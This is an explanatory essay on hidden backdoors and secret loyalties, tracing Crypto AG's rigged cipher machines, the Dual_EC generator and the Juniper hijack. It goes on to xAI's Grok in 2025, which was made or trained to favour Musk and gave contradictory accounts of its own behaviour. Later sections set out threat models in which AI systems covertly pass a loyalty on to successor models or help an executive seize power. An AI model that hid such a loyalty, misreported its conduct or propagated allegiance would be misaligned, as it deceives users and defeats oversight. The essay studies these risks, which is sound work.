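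The affair frightened the BND more than it did the CIA. The Germans also worried about spying on their European partners and about the cost of supporting a company that no longer made much money. In December 1993 they agreed to leave, and the following June they sold their shares for about $17 million, which made the CIA the sole owner.

In December 1995, *The Baltimore Sun* reported the Motorola meeting and named an NSA cryptologist who had attended it. *Der Spiegel* followed in 1996 with an account from a former employee. Crypto AG's chief executive blamed disgruntled staff and called the rest pure invention. This time some customers reacted, and by 1996 Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia had cancelled or suspended contracts.

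The CIA kept the company for another two decades, but Crypto AG became less useful to the agency as encryption moved from special machines into ordinary software. In January 2018, a Swedish entrepreneur's new company took over the product range, and the old company was wound up in 2019. German, Swiss and American journalists reported on the leaked documents on 11 February 2020, giving the public proof of the operation about two years after it had ended.

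### Who found out, and when

Finding a flaw in the machines was much easier than finding out who had put it there. Customers had identified weaknesses by 1974, four years after the purchase. The first public claim that the BND owned the company came almost 24 years after the purchase, and documentary proof took nearly 50. Engineers inside the company had good technical evidence of sabotage but could usually only guess whom it served.

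Other governments learned more, and earlier. The Americans had privately told Britain about the operation by 1973, which annoyed the Germans when they found out. Swedish intelligence probably knew from Hagelin and later from Nyberg and Widman. From 1976, Denmark, Sweden, West Germany, the Netherlands and France exchanged details of the weakened algorithms in a secret alliance called Maximator. The Soviet Union, which was not supposed to benefit, also read some of the traffic.

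Switzerland's case is the best documented because its parliament investigated. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) translates the parliamentary oversight committee's November 2020 summary. The committee found that Swiss foreign intelligence had reliable information from autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak devices. Swiss intelligence collected technical details to break the ciphers itself, and later did so with American consent.

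Among Swiss officials, the secret stayed with the head of the intelligence service, his successors and no more than two other employees. They did not tell their political superiors, even while the federal police were investigating Bühler's claims in 1994 and 1995. The police had to close the case without establishing who owned the company. When the service's director heard in 2017 how his organisation could break the ciphers, he refused to accept a written note about what to do next.

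His successor asked for a full briefing and told the defence minister in August 2019. The rest of the government learned in November, about 26 years after its intelligence service did. By then the press was already investigating. The committee concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what Crypto AG had done, because the Swiss and American services had acted by agreement.

The Swiss inquiry also provides some of the best evidence that the weakened machines remained useful after the period covered by the CIA history. Swiss intelligence was still seeking information about them after 2001, and it made its ability to break such ciphers part of the country's interception system.

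### Why repeated discovery did not end it

Historians have offered three main reasons why the operation survived so many warnings. Many customers had more pressing enemies than the United States, they lacked the money and expertise to find something better, and the agencies had exceptionally capable people inside Crypto AG.

The first reason fits Argentina in the 1970s well. Dover and Aldrich infer that competent Argentine cryptographers must have suspected American access but worried more about Chile. When the Argentine Navy found the HC-500 flaw in 1979, it wanted to use the flaw against neighbouring countries and asked Crypto AG not to warn them. But that reason doesn't fit Iran, which had treated the United States as an enemy since its 1979 revolution. In 1988, the Americans decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, between 80% and 90% of the total. It also doesn't explain why Argentina kept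 buying after a war in which it had learned that its communications were insecure.

Limited resources explain more, because buyers had difficulty telling a secure machine from an insecure one. Gretag's machines were secure, and Libya bought some, but the agencies made secure machines harder to identify by spreading damaging stories about Gretag. Egypt eventually turned to an Austrian supplier, Mils Electronic, that Western intelligence also controlled, according to the leaked documents. Even the Swiss government bought insecure equipment from another Swiss company, Omnisec. Iraq avoided the problem by insisting on machines made in Iraq.

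The timing of the lost contracts supports this explanation. Crypto AG lost little business after Bamford's book and Reagan's speech in the 1980s. By the mid-1990s, governments could use strong encryption methods that academics had examined in public, and several customers left. But the later reports were also more specific, so better alternatives may not fully explain why those customers left.

Widman's skill clearly mattered in Buenos Aires, but it can't explain how the company survived the complaints of 1976 to 1979, which came before he arrived. The agencies got through those years because they could supply a new algorithm quickly and because Wagner was good at calming customers. They also had some luck. The operation might have ended decades earlier if Frutiger had kept a copy of an ownership document, or if the Swiss police had asked the right intelligence officer.

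The three reasons also leave out what the discoverers stood to gain by keeping quiet. In Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair*, a member of the Swiss committee says the eavesdropping served Switzerland, and the article mentions a hostage affair in Libya. Britain, the Maximator countries and Moscow could read other governments' messages for as long as those governments trusted their machines. During the Lebanon crisis of the 1980s, some of the KGB's best intelligence came from cables that the Greek ambassador sent home on a Crypto AG machine, and the KGB would have lost that source by warning Athens.

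## Dual_EC: a suspected backdoor that stayed in use

Crypto AG's weaknesses were inside machines that few customers could examine properly, whereas Dual_EC was a published algorithm. In August 2007, two Microsoft researchers showed a conference of cryptographers how the algorithm's designer could have built in a backdoor. RSA Security, one of the best-known companies in the field, nevertheless kept Dual_EC as the default in a widely used product for another six years. Juniper Networks added it to its firewalls the year after the warning.

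### What a random-number generator does

Encryption depends on numbers that an eavesdropper can't guess. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers need fresh secret numbers to make the key that protects the session. They also openly send each other random numbers called nonces, which are used only once and stop an attacker from replaying an old session.

A computer can collect only a little true randomness from its hardware, so it uses an algorithm, called a generator, to stretch that into as many numbers as it needs. The generator keeps an internal number, its state. For each random number a program requests, the generator calculates an output from the state and then updates the state. These steps add no new randomness, so anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output, including the secret ones. In a sound generator, nobody can work out the state from the outputs.

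Few programmers can judge whether a generator meets that condition. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes how programmers rely on software libraries, whose developers mostly rely on standards bodies. A flaw in a standard can therefore reach products whose makers never checked the mathematics.

### The secret number behind the two points

An elliptic curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. In cryptography, the arithmetic wraps round at a very large prime number, as hours wrap round at twelve on a clock. Adding two points by a standard rule gives a third point on the curve, and multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times. A computer can multiply a point P by an enormous number s quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to find s from P and sP.

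Dual_EC uses two fixed points, P and Q. If the current state is s, the output is the x-coordinate of sQ without its first 16 bits, and the next state is the x-coordinate of sP. The weakness is the relation between the points:

P = dQ

Here P and Q are the public points and d is a whole number. Such a number exists for any two points on the curves in the standard, so its existence is not evidence of a backdoor. A backdoor requires someone to know d, and a designer could easily know it by choosing d first and calculating one point from the other.

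Someone who knows d can turn an output into the next state. The attacker tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits and uses the curve's equation to recover the full point sQ. Multiplying that by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, whose x-coordinate is the next state. The attacker uses a few more bytes of output to check which guess was right, and can then predict all later output.

An example with small ordinary numbers shows why this works. If Q is 5 and P is 15, then d is 3. A state of 4 gives an output of 4 × 5 = 20, and multiplying that by 3 gives 60, which is 4 × 15. Anyone could find d here by dividing 15 by 5, but on the curve nobody can do this kind of division in practice.

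The attack also works on real software. Bernstein and colleagues, with Stephen Checkoway and others, tested four libraries that offered Dual_EC for secure web connections. They did not know the secret number d for the official points, so they replaced them with points for which they had chosen d. On a small 16-processor cluster, breaking a connection took less than three seconds with one of RSA's libraries, about an hour with another, and between one and three hours with Microsoft's. An attacker could also record a connection and break it years later. The fourth library, a government-certified version of OpenSSL, had a fault that its certifiers had not noticed. It failed its self-test whenever someone switched Dual_EC on, so probably nobody had used Dual_EC there.

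### From draft to withdrawal

The NSA designed Dual_EC, but the published drafts did not mention this. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets standards for the civilian US government, credited its standard to two of its own staff. In October 2004 one of them, John Kelsey, asked where Q had come from. Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop that summer, replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key would be the secret number that opens the backdoor. Johnson added that the NSA had rejected another way of generating Q and had forbidden him to discuss it publicly. That method would have made the secret number much harder for the designers to know. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had not understood why Johnson's reply was significant.

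By January 2005, Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom had worked out the backdoor and applied for a patent on ways to exploit and prevent it. The application, which fully explained the backdoor, became public in July 2006, but few people noticed it until December 2013. Brown later said he had used the patent to quietly put the possibility on record, and had expected later publicity to make NIST withdraw the points.

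NIST adopted Dual_EC in June 2006 as one of four approved generators. By then, academics in Norway and the Netherlands had shown that its output was biased, meaning that some patterns of bits came up more often than they should. NIST left the bias in place rather than apply the obvious remedy of releasing far fewer bits at each step, which would also have closed the backdoor.

The first revision of the standard made the backdoor more useful. Under the 2006 rules, a program could mix fresh input, such as the time, into the state before each request. This often broke the link between the output an attacker saw and the next state. In March 2007, NIST added a step that restored the link. The official purpose was to protect earlier random numbers if someone stole the state, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler change would have protected those numbers better without helping an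 attacker.

Shumow and Ferguson gave the public warning that August in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor and did not know whether the designer had the secret number. In November, the security writer Bruce Schneier advised readers not to use Dual_EC under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would, and it left the algorithm in the standard.

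On 5 September 2013, *The New York Times*, *ProPublica* and *The Guardian* published reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The *Times* wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. According to Kostyuk and Landau, the *Times*'s first article described the standard without naming it, and the newspaper identified Dual_EC a few days later. That same month, NIST advised against using the algorithm. In April 2014, it announced that it had dropped Dual_EC from the draft of a revised standard (NIST, 2014). Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015) announced the final version.

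| Milestone | Date | Time since NIST adopted Dual_EC |
|---|---|---|
| Certicom's researchers know of the backdoor | January 2005 | 17 months before |
| Public suspicion | August 2007 | 1 year 2 months |
| Strong evidence | September 2013 | 7 years 3 months |
| NIST advises against use | September 2013 | 7 years 3 months |
| NIST drops it from the draft standard | April 2014 | 7 years 10 months |
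| NIST publishes the final standard without it | 2015 | About 9 years |

Most of the delay was the six years between suspicion and strong evidence. Cryptographers could tell from the algorithm's mathematics that someone might hold a secret number, but further study could not tell them whether anyone did. Only the designer's conduct or documents could show that, and the most important documents were classified until Snowden leaked them. NIST changed its advice within weeks of the evidence becoming public.

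### Why companies kept using it

NIST's approval gave cautious companies a reason to keep Dual_EC. They could cite a government standard in their defense, and removing it would have meant acting on a suspicion that the government had considered and dismissed.

Certification rules discouraged the most obvious repair. A vendor could have generated its own P and Q and thrown away the secret number, and NIST's standard included instructions for doing so. But many products sold to the US government need a certificate under a standard called FIPS 140-2, and a vendor that made this repair would have lost the certificate because NIST allowed certification only with the official points. The rule doesn't explain why companies kept the algorithm at all, because NIST had approved three other generators and a product could use any of them.

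Defaults explain more of why Dual_EC stayed in use. A programmer who used RSA's BSAFE library got random numbers from Dual_EC without choosing it, and might never have learned which generator was running. It remained in use even though, according to Bernstein and colleagues, it was thousands of times slower than the alternatives.

Changing a default also takes work. The library's maker has to test and release a new version, each company that uses the library has to build that version into its products, and customers have to install the update. Before 2013, few had a pressing reason to do this. In April 2014, NIST was still urging vendors to switch away from Dual_EC without waiting for the final standard, and telling government buyers to ask suppliers whether their products relied on it.

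It isn't clear how many products were at risk. NIST's certification records listed dozens of software libraries that included Dual_EC, but most also offered other generators, and some used one of those by default. The list therefore overstates how many people depended on the algorithm.

### RSA and the alleged payment

RSA made Dual_EC the default in BSAFE in 2004, two years before NIST approved it. Citing two unnamed sources who knew the contract, Menn (2013) reported for Reuters in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* that RSA had received $10 million in a deal with the NSA that made the algorithm the default. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous year. iTnews' *RSA paid $10m by NSA for encryption backdoor*, which carried more of the Reuters report, adds that the NSA then cited the government's early use of Dual_EC to argue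 successfully for NIST's approval.

RSA (2013) replied on 22 December, denying that it had made a secret contract to put a generator it knew was flawed into BSAFE or had ever taken part in a project intended to weaken its products. It said it had chosen Dual_EC when the NSA had a trusted role in improving encryption, and had relied on NIST to settle the question after the 2007 warning. RSA did not mention the $10 million in its statement. If it believed the algorithm was sound, it could have accepted the money and still been telling the truth.

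Some of Menn's interviews support that reading. Most of the dozen current and former employees he spoke to thought the company had been wrong to sign, but several also said that government officials had misled it. Princeton's centre for technology policy, CITP, thought RSA had probably not known of the flaw when it made the deal, but found its conduct after 2007 much harder to excuse. NIST's approval could justify keeping Dual_EC as an option for customers who wanted it, but NIST had never recommended it as a default. RSA did not warn developers against using the default until 19 September 2013, two weeks after the Snowden reports, according to an update in *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013).

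### What is known about the NSA's role

There is very good evidence that the NSA supplied the algorithm and its points. Kelsey has confirmed this publicly. He also reported that the agency told the American standards committee it had generated P and Q "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for certification. The email about Q shows that the NSA discouraged a safer method. The United States also promoted the algorithm abroad. In 2003 it objected to an entire draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and offered a 153-page replacement that contained Dual_EC with the same points. ISO adopted a version in 2005.

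The public evidence strongly suggests, but doesn't prove, that the NSA kept the secret number. No outsider has published the number, but Kostyuk and Landau write that there was "strong reason to believe" the NSA knew it. Outsiders also don't know how often the agency used the backdoor, if it did, or whose messages it read. On this point, historians know more about Crypto AG, because the CIA's own account records how much traffic the agencies could read.

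Richard George, a technical director at the NSA until 2011, gave an innocent explanation in a 2014 talk. He said the agency had wanted to use Dual_EC itself, had expected nobody else to want something so slow and ugly, and had been happy for other people to choose their own points. His last claim is hard to reconcile with a rule that denied certification to anyone who did so. According to Menn's sources, the NSA had also paid a company to give the algorithm to customers by default. George challenged critics to generate their own points and show that the attack worked in practice, but Bernstein and colleagues had already posted a demonstration the month before.

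### Juniper: a backdoor that changed hands

Juniper's NetScreen firewalls protect office networks and connect them across the public internet through encrypted links called virtual private networks (VPNs). Their operating system, ScreenOS, gained Dual_EC in 2008. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, Checkoway and colleagues (2016) reverse-engineered successive versions of ScreenOS to find out what had happened to it.

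Juniper had used its own Q instead of the NSA's. It also meant to pass Dual_EC's output through a second generator, so that an eavesdropper would never see the raw numbers the attack requires. But the two parts of the program shared a counter, and the first part left it at its final value. As a result, the loop that should have run the second generator never ran, and the program output the raw numbers. The same 2008 release lengthened the nonces in VPN connections from 20 bytes to 32, which gave an eavesdropper enough output to recover the state. The researchers could not establish whether anyone had made these changes on purpose.

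In 2012, unidentified intruders replaced Juniper's Q with another. They presumably made the new point themselves and so knew its secret number. They did not have to write eavesdropping software or weaken the encryption, because everything else the attack needed was already in place. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed this by installing their own Q on a real NetScreen device. They could then decrypt a VPN session using only a recording of it.

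The substitution would also have shut out anyone who knew the secret number behind Juniper's original Q, because that number would not work on devices that received the new Q. A designer who builds a backdoor that only the holder of a secret can use may therefore lose it to anyone who can replace the value that the secret matches.

Customers installed the new Q through ordinary updates that Juniper issued in August and September 2012. Those who delayed updating were safer from the intruders. Juniper built later releases on the altered code, so the change persisted through more than three years of updates without the intruders having to return.

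Public alarm about Dual_EC did not expose the intruders' change to Juniper's software. After the Snowden reports in 2013, the company acknowledged that ScreenOS used the algorithm but told customers that Juniper's own points and the second generator made this safe. By then the intruders' Q had been in the software for about a year, and the second generator had been failing to run for five years. Juniper had addressed the algorithm's design, but nobody seems to have compared the Q in the current software with the one the company originally chose.

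Juniper found the unauthorised code in an internal review and disclosed it on 17 December 2015, together with a separate backdoor that let anyone with a certain password log in to the devices. Its emergency update restored the old Q but kept Dual_EC, so customers still had to take Juniper's word that nobody knew the secret number behind that point. In January 2016, after outside researchers had published their first findings, Juniper promised to remove Dual_EC.

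## Grok in 2025: favouring an owner, noticed by users

The intruders' change to Juniper's firewalls went unnoticed for more than three years, partly because customers' connections kept working normally. Users were much faster to notice changes to Grok, which xAI runs on Elon Musk's social network X. In 2025, they caught Grok ignoring sources that criticised Musk (February), bringing up South African politics in answers about baseball (May) and looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own (July). Each time, users posted evidence within days, and xAI changed Grok within a week.

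### Instructions and learned dispositions

The February and May episodes came from Grok's system prompt, text that a company puts before every conversation for the model to read along with the user's question. It might give today's date, describe the search tools or set rules about tone. An employee with access can edit it in minutes, and the change immediately affects every new conversation. Undoing the edit removes its effect just as quickly, because the model's weights never changed.

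A disposition learned in training is stored in the model's weights. Nobody can read or delete it as they could a line in a prompt, and it remains when the prompt changes. Developers can also alter a model's internal workings directly. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic found the parts of its model that represented the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified them. This took far more work than editing a prompt. The altered model brought the bridge into love stories and advice on how to spend ten dollars.

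Replacing a model may remove a learned disposition, but an instruction remains if the company gives the new model the same prompt. xAI came close to demonstrating this in July 2025, when Grok 4's prompt allowed politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, was surprised to see that line because xAI had apparently just removed it from Grok 3's prompt after a scandal over extremist posts.

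### February: an instruction to ignore critics

xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025. Users soon found that when they asked who spread the most misinformation on X, it often named Musk. By the weekend, some found that it no longer gave a name. A user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots that explained the change, according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation."

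Users could get this text by asking for it. The Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen printed one such conversation in *Så förklarade Grok sin censur av anklagelsen mot Elon Musk*. The prompt that Grok recited included the time, 3:41 a.m. Pacific time on Sunday 23 February. The user could also read the model's reasoning, in which it first drafted the answer "Elon Musk", then came to the instruction, called the situation a paradox and declined to name anyone. The instruction didn't work reliably. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Grok Briefly Censored Criticism of Musk and Trump* (2025) quotes an exchange, reported by Business Insider, in which Grok still called Musk a "notable contender".

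Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder and its head of engineering, replied on X the same day. He wrote that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that xAI had removed it as soon as users pointed it out. He said Musk had not been involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Fortune). He also blamed the employee's background at OpenAI.

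Some people doubted this account. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked whether staff could change the prompt without review. In *Grok Grok*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised xAI for admitting the change and reversing it quickly, but he thought the employee had understood the company's culture well and had done what its leaders seemed to want. If so, Grok came to favour its owner without any order from him, and someone could train a loyalty into a model in the same way.

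Babuschkin did not give the date of the change, so nobody outside xAI can calculate exactly how long it took to find. The instruction can't have been in Grok 3's public prompt for more than six days, because the model was no older than that.

### May: an unauthorised change

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers questions on X. Users who asked it about unrelated subjects began getting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that the country's white farmers are victims of a racial campaign. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* gives as examples questions about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. CNBC reproduced the behaviour.

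Users could see that something was wrong without investigating, because the replies were public posts and many had nothing to do with the question. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

Finding the cause took longer. Grok's explanations of its own behaviour didn't help because they contradicted each other. Space Daily reported that Grok told CNBC nobody had programmed it to promote the idea, but told another user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. xAI published its explanation late on 15 May, less than two days after the change, blaming an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated company policy. The statement did not identify the person responsible or their motive.

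xAI's controls failed again three months after the February episode. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the company admitted someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to add further checks, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. The episode is mainly evidence about insiders, because at least one could change what Grok told users across X without approval. An insider would need more access and skill to change a model's training, but would face the same kind of control, a review that colleagues can bypass.

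Publishing the prompts gave outsiders only a partial view of Grok's instructions. Late on 7 July, xAI updated the code behind Grok's replies on X, and the next day the account posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused its replies that evening, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) describes. Willison read the prompts on GitHub and picked out the lines he thought were responsible. After investigating, xAI blamed different lines. One of them told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and it had never appeared in the published prompts. The July posts did not favour Musk, but they show that outsiders can miss a harmful instruction because the company's published prompts leave it out.

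### July: searching for Musk's opinion

xAI released Grok 4 late on Wednesday 9 July. Within two days, users on X had noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before answering a controversial question. Willison, an independent AI researcher, heard about this from another researcher, Jeremy Howard, who was passing on other users' reports. Willison bought a subscription for $22.50 and reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt.

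He asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The reasoning displayed beside the answer included a web search for Musk's stance and a search of Musk's posts on X for words such as "Israel" and "Gaza". The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok then answered "Israel". Other users saw similar searches when they asked about abortion and American immigration, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025).

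The behaviour was inconsistent. Another user asked the same question, and Grok looked for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom one should support, rather than whom Grok supported, he got a long comparison of both sides' arguments.

Willison also asked for the system prompt and the search tool's instructions, and neither mentioned Musk. The prompt told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. His best guess was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, so its reasoning often turned to Musk when someone asked for its opinion. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this.

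xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July, six days after the release. When someone asked Grok 4 what it thought, the company wrote, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for the views of xAI or Musk so that it could align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

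This was a change to the prompt, so the underlying tendency probably remained in the weights. Developers who built products on Grok 4 and wrote their own prompts would not necessarily have included the new line. They would also have had more trouble noticing the behaviour, because the API did not show the model's reasoning.

Grok later favoured Musk again, ranking him above everyone else in history at almost any task users named. 404 Media's *Elon Musk Could Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History* inferred that someone had adjusted the chatbot in the previous few days. The absurd answers spread quickly on social media, but they did not show whether the cause was a prompt, further training or an accident.

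### Which episodes favoured a principal

| Episode | Began | Users noticed | xAI's response | Favoured a principal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore sources | Unknown, at most six days earlier in Grok 3 | 23 February | Removed the instruction the same day | Yes, Musk and Trump |
| South Africa replies | About 3:15 a.m., 14 May | Within hours | Explained the change on 15 May | Unclear |
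| Searches for Musk's views | 9 July, with Grok 4 | By 11 July | Added a line to the prompt by 15 July | Sometimes, Musk |

The February instruction comes closest to deliberate favouritism, since someone wrote it to keep criticism of two named men out of Grok's answers. But it was a line in a prompt and did not give the model a lasting disposition to serve either man. Grok's answers could even mention that the instruction conflicted with its sources.

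The beneficiary of the May change is harder to identify. Musk had accused South African leaders of pushing for a genocide of white people, so the replies raised a cause of his. But raising it with someone who had asked about baseball did him no obvious good, and it embarrassed his company. The change could equally have come from an employee with strong political views, a clumsy attempt to please Musk, or a plan to serve him.

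In July, the tendency was in the model itself and could tilt answers towards Musk's opinions. That is why *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites a deployed model that was found to consult one individual's views "systematically". That word is too strong, because the behaviour varied a lot with the wording of the prompt and from one attempt to the next. A secret loyalty also has to be deliberate, and xAI treated these searches as an unintended fault. Outsiders haven't seen the training records that could confirm this, but Willison's explanation accounts for what users saw without assuming an attacker.

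### Why users found these cases so quickly

The behaviour was frequent and easy to see, and Grok has a very large audience. Users could read its prompt in February and its searches in July. Many already expected Musk to influence his own chatbot, so they readily suspected him. Once one person shared a screenshot, thousands of others could try the same thing.

A competent attacker would avoid most of this. If Grok 4 had relied on what it had learned about Musk's opinions in training instead of searching for them, Willison would have seen only the word "Israel", an answer many people would give. If the tendency had appeared only for certain users, such as government officials drafting rules for social networks, he might not have been able to reproduce it.

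Suppose a hypothetical chatbot gives a million answers a day, 1% of them contain something odd, and one in a hundred of the people who receive an odd answer complains publicly. There would be 100 complaints a day. If a loyalty instead affected one answer in a million, and was subtle enough that only one recipient in 10,000 would recognise it and complain, the first complaint would take about 27 years on average. The chance of any complaint during a single year of service would be less than 4%, and other users who tried to check the complaint would probably see nothing unusual.

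The table's discovery times also come only from behaviour that people discovered. If there was a fourth change to Grok in 2025 that nobody has noticed, it has no discovery time to include. Averaging the known cases would therefore make hidden behaviour look much easier to find than it is.

Even a change that people notice may never be explained. On 13 April 2025, seven weeks after xAI removed the February instruction, The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reported that Grok had again stopped naming Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation. It now answered that the question was difficult to settle, even when the reporter rephrased it. Both Grok 2 and Grok 3 did this, which suggests that the cause was something they shared, such as a prompt or a search system. The reporter inferred that xAI had changed the answer on purpose, but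 this time had no leaked instruction to prove it. A developer might also want a chatbot to be cautious about a disputed question for ordinary reasons.

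## A three-generation scenario: reinsertion by people or carry-forward by models

Someone at xAI had to write each new line in Grok's prompt, and colleagues had a chance to notice each edit. An attacker who wants a loyalty to outlast several models runs the same risk of being noticed as long as a person must insert it into each one. In October 2025, Dave Banerjee published a scenario about when AI systems could take over inserting it.

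### Agent-A, Agent-B and Agent-C

Banerjee imagines three AI systems developed a year apart: Agent-A in 2030, Agent-B in 2031 and Agent-C in 2032. Agent-A can't reliably give its successor a loyalty, Agent-B barely can, and Agent-C can do it easily. He also assumes the attacker has access to "helpful-only" versions of all three, which follow instructions without the usual refusals.

If the attacker starts with Agent-A, a person has to implant the loyalty by hand. When Agent-B replaces Agent-A a year later, the person has to do it again, and colleagues get a second chance to ask what that person is doing.

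An attacker who waits for Agent-B can order it to make itself loyal. Agent-B then passes the loyalty to Agent-C without further help, so an investigator who discovers it in Agent-C may find nothing linking it to a person. But Agent-B is only just capable of this. Banerjee expects it to need a lot of time and computing power to develop a working method, so the attacker runs some risk of being caught. Agent-C could do the same work faster and with fewer mistakes.

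| Attacker starts with | What a person must do | What happens at the next generation | Main risk of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-A (2030) | Implant the loyalty by hand | The person must tamper again, with Agent-B | Two separate acts by a person |
| Agent-B (2031) | Give one order | Agent-B passes the loyalty to Agent-C | The order, and Agent-B's long and costly work |
| Agent-C (2032) | Give one order | Agent-C passes the loyalty on easily | Mostly the order |

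Suppose, for illustration, that each act by a person carries a 20% chance of being caught. If the risks are independent, an attacker who starts with Agent-A and has to act twice has a 36% chance of being caught, compared with 20% for one who starts with Agent-C and acts once.

Banerjee concludes that an attacker would wait for a system like Agent-C. He thinks there was little to gain by starting in 2025, because a loyal Claude Opus 4 could not have done anything valuable for its principal and users would soon have noticed the loyalty, which the model was not clever enough to hide.

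Waiting also carries risks, because an insider may change jobs and the company may improve its security before Agent-C arrives. Banerjee acknowledges that an early attempt would at least teach the attacker whether the method worked. His argument applies only to attackers who want lasting influence. Someone who wants security flaws in this year's banking software has no reason to wait until 2032. The scenario is therefore a better guide to when a patient attacker with reliable access would start than to when the first attack will happen.

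### One order and a chain of loyal models

Six months before Banerjee's post, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described a similar chain in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups. They worried most about the leaders of AI companies. A chief executive who had replaced most employees with obedient AI systems could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would make its own successors loyal to him too, until a loyal system controlled military equipment.

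The first systems in this chain only need to obey the chief executive, which his staff may regard as normal, so they don't need a secret loyalty. The report gives the example of a fictional American government project in 2030, whose director replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He later orders those systems to make all new models loyal to him, and outside testers can't detect this loyalty because the project is so far ahead of everyone else.

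The three authors did not think anyone could easily give a model a hidden loyalty in April 2025. Models could already deceive users, but only in basic ways that were easy to discover, and training a model to do so took so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. They expected automation to remove this obstacle because AI systems would do the work and few people would be left to watch.

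Banerjee (2026) goes further, claiming that a loyalty could continue indefinitely, which would require every handover to work. If each one succeeded 95% of the time, the chance of an unbroken chain would be about 60% after ten generations and 36% after twenty. A failure might not be final, though, if older loyal agents were still working at the company and could try again. These percentages also apply only if a loyalty can survive the move to a new model at all, which experiments would have to test.

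Whether a company ends up closer to Agent-A's situation or Agent-C's depends on how much AI research its agents can do and on who checks their work, and these can change separately. If people still inspect the training data and approve each change, an agent with Agent-C's abilities is in much the same position as a dishonest employee. It may succeed, but it risks discovery with every new model. A company could also hand the checking to AI before its agents can carry a loyalty forward, which would make reinsertion easier for a human attacker.

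### How much AI research was automated by late 2026

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the six-step scale that Epoch AI devised and Anthropic uses to measure automation. At AL0, AI has no part in a task. At AL3 it "collaborates", doing large pieces of the task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. At AL5 it identifies a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without human involvement.

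Claude's 26% share of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 was at AL4. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it did not reach AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. Agent-C would need to be close to AL5, at least in the work that shapes its successor.

Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

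In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, it hopes to have an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

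The intern still needed a lot of human help. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) summarises newer figures that OpenAI published on 18 November. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate.

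The rates also varied by kind of work. Without help, agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but only 35% of assignments to launch one. An agent may learn a great deal about a run by monitoring it, but launching runs would give it more influence over the next model.

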